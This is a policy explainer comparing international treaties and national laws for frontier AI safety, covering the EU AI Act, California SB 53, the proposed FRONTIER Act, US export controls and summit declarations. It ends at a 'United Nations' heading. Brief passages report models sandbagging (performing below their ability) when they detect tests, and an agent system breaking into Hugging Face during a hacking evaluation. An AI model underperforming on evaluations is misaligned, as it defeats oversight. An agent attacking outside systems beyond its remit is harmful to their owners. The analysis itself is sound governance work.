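# Treaties and National Regulation for AI Safety: What Each Can Do and What Public Pressure Adds

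## What can a treaty do that a national law cannot, and the reverse?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. A national law is a rule that one state makes for the people and companies under its jurisdiction. Governments can use either to reduce the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text, produce software and answer scientific questions, and other firms build them into their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the dangers into three groups. These are malicious use, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon; malfunctions, which range from unreliability to a system that escapes its operators'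 control; and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy.

Companies build most of these models. Of the notable models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A legislature can order a company on its territory to test a model and can send an inspector to check that it did. A treaty obliges governments, and usually affects developers only once a government has turned it into national law. But a treaty gives each government a legal claim on the conduct of the other governments that joined, which no legislature can create by its own vote.

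### From the negotiating table to the company

Suppose states want a rule that no developer may release a frontier model before testing it for dangerous capabilities. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the international part of the procedure. It covers treaties between states, so companies would not be parties.

Government representatives first negotiate which models the testing duty covers, what counts as a test and who may claim an exemption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless they choose a different rule. Elsewhere, every participating state must agree. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the testing duty.

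Signature comes next. It can express final consent if the treaty says so, but many treaties require ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty it has signed as binding. Until then, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this obligation ends if it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory would probably breach the obligation if it banned pre-release testing, but probably not if it just hadn't passed a testing law yet.

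Who must approve ratification depends on each country's constitution. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so the government can negotiate and sign a treaty but fail to ratify it. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. The treaty must permit the reservation, and the reservation must not contradict the treaty's purpose. For example, a government might accept the testing duty for commercial models but exclude military ones.

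The treaty then enters into force on the terms it sets, often a minimum number of ratifications. If it sets no terms, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Entry into force can take years. The Vienna Convention itself opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. The treaty does not bind states that stay out, so if a country with a leading AI industry declined to join, the treaty would place no new limits on what its developers could do at home.

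Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, calls the domestic stage implementation, which means putting an international commitment into practice through legislation, regulations, institutions and enforcement. In the testing example, a parliament passes a statute that places the duty on companies and names a regulator. The regulator writes the detail, such as which tests a developer must run and how long before release it must hand over the results. Inspectors ask for the records and may repeat some of the tests. A developer that skipped required tests faces a fine or an order to withhold the model. Some constitutions let courts apply certain treaties directly, without a statute, but courts have no testing laboratories or inspectors, so a duty of this kind would still need domestic institutions to carry it out.

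A treaty can fail at any stage of its implementation. A parliament can pass a statute narrower than the treaty. A regulator can lack engineers, and Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research. The tests may mislead, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and can perform below their ability when tested. A developer could therefore comply with the statute and still release a dangerous model. If a government never implements the treaty, the other parties ordinarily have a complaint against that government but no power to fine its companies.

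A national law does not have to wait for states to negotiate a treaty, but it can still be slow. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Their example is rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute (the processing used to train a model, counted in operations). Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more compute when the model answers a question, which makes the threshold a weaker measure of danger. A legislature can update such a threshold by its own vote. Under the default rule for treaties with many parties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so some member states could apply the new threshold while others keep the old one. Negotiators can avoid this by writing a quicker amendment procedure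 into the original treaty, if they can agree on one.

Because treaties are hard to change, they can also make national laws harder to repeal. A new government can repeal a testing statute as easily as its predecessor passed it, and owes no foreign government an explanation. But if a treaty requires the statute, repealing it puts the state in breach unless the state first withdraws from the treaty in a way that the treaty or general international law allows.

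### When a rule binds, and when it works

States often choose soft law instead of a treaty. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that states or companies endorse without legal obligation, such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. However, an agreement that states intend international law to govern is a treaty under the United Nations definition, whatever its title. Soft law is quicker to conclude, restricts governments less, and leaves them room to change course when they are unsure what a rule will do. Companies can sign it too. But a signatory can abandon its commitments without breaking any law. In practice, the difference between soft law and a treaty is one of degree. A binding treaty that requires "appropriate" testing but appoints nobody to interpret the word may constrain a developer less than a precise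 pledge would.

Whether a rule is binding, whether people comply with it and whether it is effective are separate questions. Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whether or not the rule caused it. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that the rule causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Raustiala shows that compliance can be high even when effectiveness is low. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas roughly equal to what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was almost perfect but the quotas restrained almost nobody. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied with many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped producing and therefore stopped polluting. Similarly, if investors lost interest in AI, developers could comply with a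 cap on training compute without the cap having changed their behaviour.

The reverse also happens. In a made-up example, ten developers each run a week of in-house tests before releasing a model. If a treaty requires a week of in-house tests, all ten comply and nothing changes. If a treaty instead requires eight weeks of independent testing, which none of them did before, and six obey, compliance is only 60%. Yet six models receive extra scrutiny, assuming their developers would not have sought it anyway. Comparing the two treaties by compliance rate would therefore favor the less effective one.

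That near-perfect whaling record also relied on self-reported catches, and evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its figures and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin. Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether other parties are complying, and self-reported numbers are weak evidence. Enforcement means imposing penalties, loss of benefits or other consequences for breaking a rule. An AI treaty would need both at two levels. Each national regulator would have to check its own developers and punish them if necessary, and the other governments would have to check that the regulator was doing so.

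### Who answers to whom

A rule also needs a body that the people under it must answer to. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* is about the European Union, but its definition of accountability applies to AI with little strain. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks an actor, a forum or possible consequences does not meet this definition.

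On this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. A developer that posts its test results on a website, when and how it chooses, has informed the public but has not had to answer to anyone. It becomes accountable if a law requires it to give the same results to a regulator that can ask follow-up questions and stop the release. Consultation is not accountability either, because it happens before a decision and accountability concerns past conduct. A government that invites comments on a draft AI law gives people influence over the text, which may matter a great deal, but nobody has had to justify anything yet.

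Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them. He defines consequences broadly, to include both fines and ruined reputations, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman or audit office usually cannot punish an agency, but it can expose waste to a parliament, which presses a minister, who presses the agency. He also lists journalists as possible forums. A body that tests AI models but cannot fine anyone can therefore be part of a working system of accountability, provided that somebody with power acts on its findings.

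Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI, with the party responsible for a system answering the questions. The forum may be a regulator, a manager who reviews a development team, or a group that commissions an audit and publicises it. Citizens can also hold policymakers to account for their AI policies at elections. Kun argues that there is no accountability without sanctions, and he judges that neither market pressure nor legal requirements are yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Car companies, by contrast, cannot refuse to have their vehicles inspected, he writes, because the law requires it. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

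In the testing example, the developer answers to a regulator, backed by courts that can order payment. The government answers at home to its parliament and voters, who can remove it. Under a treaty it also answers to the other parties, but consequences are harder to impose. States have no common police force, and a tribunal or inspectorate has only the powers they agreed to give it. Governments therefore rely largely on measures against each other, such as protesting, withdrawing benefits or ceasing to meet their own treaty obligations. National law has stronger means of holding a company to account, but it has no means of doing the same to a foreign government.

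### Harms that one state can stop, and harms that it cannot

Treaties are useful mainly because AI harms can cross borders. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why AI governance is an international issue. Developers deploy systems far from where they built them, so the harm may fall on people whose government had no part in supervising the work. Firms can relocate to escape strict rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Some governments have much less capacity to govern AI than others, and incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

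Rivalry between companies and between states is a further reason. A company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A national law can solve this problem among the firms it covers by imposing the same delay on all of them, but it leaves them all exposed to competitors abroad. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and a state may hold back from safety measures if it believes, even mistakenly, that others are not adopting comparable ones.

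Bengio and colleagues also describe drawbacks of coordination. It limits national sovereignty and leaves each country less room to fit rules to its own institutions and culture. It can also require long negotiations among governments with different priorities and values. Finally, it reduces experimentation. Countries that regulate differently can learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a bad common rule affects every country that adopts it. Bengio and colleagues leave open where the benefits of coordination outweigh these drawbacks.

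The answer depends partly on the harm. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and the system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The bank, the applicants and the regulator are all in one country, so its government can forbid the practice, fine the bank and order compensation, whatever other governments do. The developer may be foreign, but the government can act on the bank instead.

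In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. If one state made such safeguards compulsory, a developer in another state could still publish an equally capable model without them, including its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone could then copy the model, alter it and run it out of the developer's sight. The first state's residents would be exposed even if every developer there obeyed the law. Preventing such a release therefore depends on every state where someone can build such a model. The same reasoning would apply to a system that escaped its operators' control and did damage across borders, though how likely that is remains uncertain.

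The two cases differ in whether sound national rules, obeyed by everyone they cover, would keep the harm from reaching a country's residents. They would for the biased loan but not for the weapon. Many harms fall somewhere between. A government cannot stop every foreign criminal from using AI to attack its hospitals, but it can require the hospitals to secure their networks. Even against biological weapons, it can take some measures alone, such as controlling the sale of materials an attacker would need. A state with a large market can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, which gives its law some influence on conduct outside its borders, known as extraterritorial effect.

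The number of governments a cross-border rule must include can also change. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which keeps the number of places that can do it small. Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, because states or groups that could never have paid to train the model can then run and modify it.

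## What does national AI regulation require today, and where does its reach end?

Outside China, most of the law now in force for frontier AI requires developers to describe their safety work and report serious failures, but lets them decide when a model is ready for release. Some regulators can step in after release, and in 2026 the European Union and the United States both did so for the first time. The EU sent formal questions to developers, and the United States issued an export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

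### The rules on developers

The EU's AI Act has the widest coverage. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. Each provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological materials, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

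Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but nobody could punish a breach for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.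 So a year after the duty began, dozens of providers had apparently not met one of its simpler parts. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Requests for information come before formal proceedings, and no fine on a model provider is publicly known.

Legislators have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million. This maximum is more than double the maximum fine for ignoring the weapons risks of a frontier model.

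In the United States, states have passed AI laws before Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general enforces a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed, a site that tracks AI bills. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. No fines under SB 53 are publicly known.

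New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the first half of 2026. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and the state's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. Neither text would require developers to pass an audit.

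China regulates public-facing AI services more than the models behind them. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm, and in practice it needs the regulator's clearance before launch. Much of this review concerns political content. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

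| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers on the EU market, with more duties for the most advanced models | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; for the most advanced models, risk reduction and incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
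| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report at each release, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The state emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
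| China's interim measures (in force since August 2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, algorithm registration, content controls | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### The federal proposal and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They would all have to publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.

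Larger developers would have to do more, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a private verifier licensed by the government and give that verifier access to unredacted records at any time. Violations would be fined up to $1 million per day. A company at the bottom of the top tier spends about $9 million a day on AI, so it could afford the fine, but bad publicity might hurt it more.

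The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, a crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading control. Weighing benefits against risk sets no upper limit on the risk, so a verifier who expected a model to cure several diseases could approve it despite a substantial chance of disaster.

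The bill's strongest power, in Section 8, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to stop a model.

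The bill lets officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training compute, those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

As introduced, Section 9(b) would preempt, or override, state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although a court might read "new" as sparing existing laws. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as consumer protection law.

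On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces this clause with floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stand. If the federal law required one audit a year and a state required two, the July text would block the state's rule and the new version would keep it. Many comparisons will be harder. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which has no answer yet because the full bill text is not available. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

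For now, the only federal arrangement that covers safety at the leading US companies in general is voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The FRONTIER Act also relies on outside auditors, but a large developer that skipped its audit would face daily fines. A company that ignored the accord would break no law. If anyone found out, its reputation might suffer, which Bovens would count as a consequence.

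### How one country's rules reach others

Governments most commonly regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their markets. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou must follow the AI Act if it wants European customers, and the EU bases fines on worldwide turnover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for showing compliance. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the Act. The signatures suggest that most large developers think access to the European market is worth some administrative work, but they do not show whether any company has changed how it builds models.

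The Commission's power to fine also depends on politics. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission must therefore consider the risk of American retaliation when deciding whether to fine an American AI company.

The United States can also use export controls to restrict foreign developers that have no American customers, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But the controls applied to shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries' data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

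On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide large amounts of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts serving such a customer. It also requires licences for shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

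Enforcement relies on suppliers checking their customers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre will not disclose who uses its chips, the supplier must presume that the use is forbidden. The rule also puts duties directly on data centre operators outside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has this authority. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover computing services and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

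Chip controls affect who can build advanced AI, but they do not require anyone to build it safely. The United States does not require safety tests from a Chinese company that obtains a licence or trains its model on Chinese chips. The controls also change with the government's priorities. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

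The United States went further in June 2026, when it applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for one model, Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the 12 June order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

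Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but it objected that this order did not follow a fair, fact-based process.

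The episode shows that a government can act on its own developers very quickly, with global effects. Customers in other countries lost the models overnight, and their governments had no formal say. But the legal basis was new. The department treated access to a model as an export, and cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might obtain it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps still use the June method by citing the military intelligence danger instead.

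### Where the reach ends

A foreign developer that wants neither a country's customers nor its chips has little reason to follow that country's law. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only developers operating in US interstate or foreign commerce. A regulator can block a foreign website or fine a local subsidiary, but it cannot inspect a laboratory abroad without the host government's permission.

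Downloadable weights make the problem worse, because controlling the developer no longer controls the model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model. But it would not bind a stranger in another country who had already downloaded the weights, because that person would not be acting in concert with the developer, and it would not delete the copy. The EU can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that does not remove the copies people already have. A national law therefore has to work before the weights are released.

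Relocation is a smaller problem than companies sometimes suggest, at least where a law applies to anyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but it has since signed the code of practice. Moving its offices would not have exempted it unless it also gave up its European customers. Computing is easier to move than a company, and Chinese developers' use of data centres in Southeast Asia shows how quickly it can shift to places where a rule does not apply.

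The EU's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and China's measures exempt models that companies do not release. But a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, an agent system running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported that this happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

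SB 53 covers part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require similar reports and allow internal use to be suspended. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and in July the victim noticed before the company did. Rules on internal use will therefore be weak unless outsiders can inspect the company.

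Finally, regulators may fail to use their powers. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a European business group, complaining that Europe stayed silent after the Hugging Face attack. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would "set the tone for years". The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this concern, but the Commission has moved more slowly than the events it is asking about.

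American chip controls have a similar problem. The Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times investigation described by Lau and colleagues, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage.

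### Does regulation hand the lead to rivals?

Many officials and companies argue that strict rules would slow domestic developers but not their foreign rivals, and that falling behind would make the country less safe. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

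In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that dropping safety rules does not make a country more secure. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but rejects three other assumptions behind the case for deregulation: that a lead would last long enough to matter, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the extra speed would make the country safer than oversight would.

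On the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which makes it hard to believe that skipping a few months of testing would secure a lasting advantage. But his figure comes from a 2025 report, and a small gap in general performance could hide a larger one in a dangerous skill such as hacking. The narrow gap also partly supports the other side, because if a rival is only a few months behind, a delay of a few months could lose the lead altogether.

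Abiri could answer that the rival would not keep the lead for long either. That is plausible while advances spread quickly, but less so if AI systems began to do much of the work of improving AI, because a short lead might then grow. Legislators are already considering this possibility, and Trahan's reworked bill would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. But losing control of a system would also be most dangerous in that situation, so skipping safety tests would be riskier as well as more tempting.

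Whether a rule slows innovation depends on what it requires. Abiri argues that good regulation can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment, but he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI because a few months can matter more there. Publishing a safety framework or paying an auditor should take little time or money for a company that spends a billion dollars on AI. The worry that rivals will get ahead is much stronger when a company is ordered to stop using a model.

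The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier safety, so it does not settle what frontier safety laws cost.

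Abiri's case is strongest on security. Removing safeguards from an American model does not stop a Chinese model from helping criminals, and it gives them an American model to use too. The Trump administration seems to accept part of this point, since it restricted Anthropic's models over a suspected flaw in their safeguards even while arguing for American dominance. A government can also try to keep its lead by limiting a rival's chip supply, without dropping any safety rules at home. Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, American developers may have some time for testing.

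Abiri shows that abandoning rules at home is a poor defence against dangerous models from abroad, but does not show that keeping those rules would protect a country from such models. Domestic rules remove one source of danger, but the country remains exposed to untested foreign models.

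## What have countries agreed about AI so far?

As of 4 December 2026, no intergovernmental agreement in force restricts how anyone develops frontier AI. Governments have concluded one binding treaty specifically about AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but it has not taken effect because too few have ratified it. The other agreements are either non-binding commitments or arrangements to talk. The United States and China both take part in several of these, mostly those that require very little of them.

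| Agreement | Binding? | Restricts frontier development? | Can anyone verify it? | Does a breach cost anything? | United States and China in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | No | No | Reputation at most | Both |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | No | No, but promises shared risk thresholds | No | Reputation at most | United States only |
| Council of Europe convention (opened 2024) | Once in force | Hardly: most pre-release research is exempt | Parties would report to each other | Criticism by other parties | United States signed but has not ratified; China has not signed |
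| Paris summit statement (2025) | No | No | No | Reputation at most | China only |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Creates two bodies but no duties for developers | No | The panel reviews evidence but cannot inspect | Nothing to breach | Both, as UN members |
| Delhi declaration (February 2026) | No | No | No | Reputation at most | Both |
| G20 Carolina Principles (September 2026) | No | No, and discourages new regulators | No | Reputation at most | Both |
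| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | No | Asks for tests before release | No, but proposes a body that could | Reputation at most | Neither |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No known legal duty | No | No | Distrust between the two | Both |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | Asks for tests and ways to shut models down | Partly, if companies admit outside testers | Reputation at most | Neither government, but some US companies |
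| US-China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | No known legal duty | No, concerns military use | No | Distrust between the two | Both, by the US account |

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

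The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. A waiting period of about three months follows, so even if four governments ratified today, the convention would not bind anyone until April 2027.

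The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act, so its ratification gave developers in Europe little or nothing new to do. The convention might make the Act slightly harder to repeal, but parties may amend their declarations at any time, so the EU could switch to other measures.

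The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which AI agents broke into another organisation's computers might meet that condition. But the convention does not require developers to check a model for hacking or weapons skills before releasing it.

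Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how governments apply it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) notes that this body will not be a court and will not be able to impose sanctions. The article also cites Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments that signed it can say they support the first binding AI treaty, and most haven't yet had to change any laws.

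### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was about safety. The United States, China and India all signed its declaration, in which governments agreed to work together on the risks of frontier models. No later summit text with the same focus on those risks has been backed by all three countries.

Governments made their most specific promise at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 27 governments and the EU committed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible safety tests. China did not sign. The signatories have not published any such thresholds. If they had agreed on, say, a limit on how much a model may help with biological weapons, regulators in 27 countries could have written the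 same limit into law.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers had replaced "Safety" in the event's name with "Action". The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China and India signed the final statement but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Their reasons differed, according to Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. US Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. Vance's objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which regulated nothing. Its concrete results, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), included a platform for public-interest AI and plans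 to study AI's effects on energy use and jobs.

The Delhi summit in February 2026 attracted the most support. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration covering skills, access, energy efficiency and economic growth. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and called for a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks, which they described as voluntary and non-binding. The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but the text contained less that a developer might object to.

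In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With four weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement.

### The United Nations

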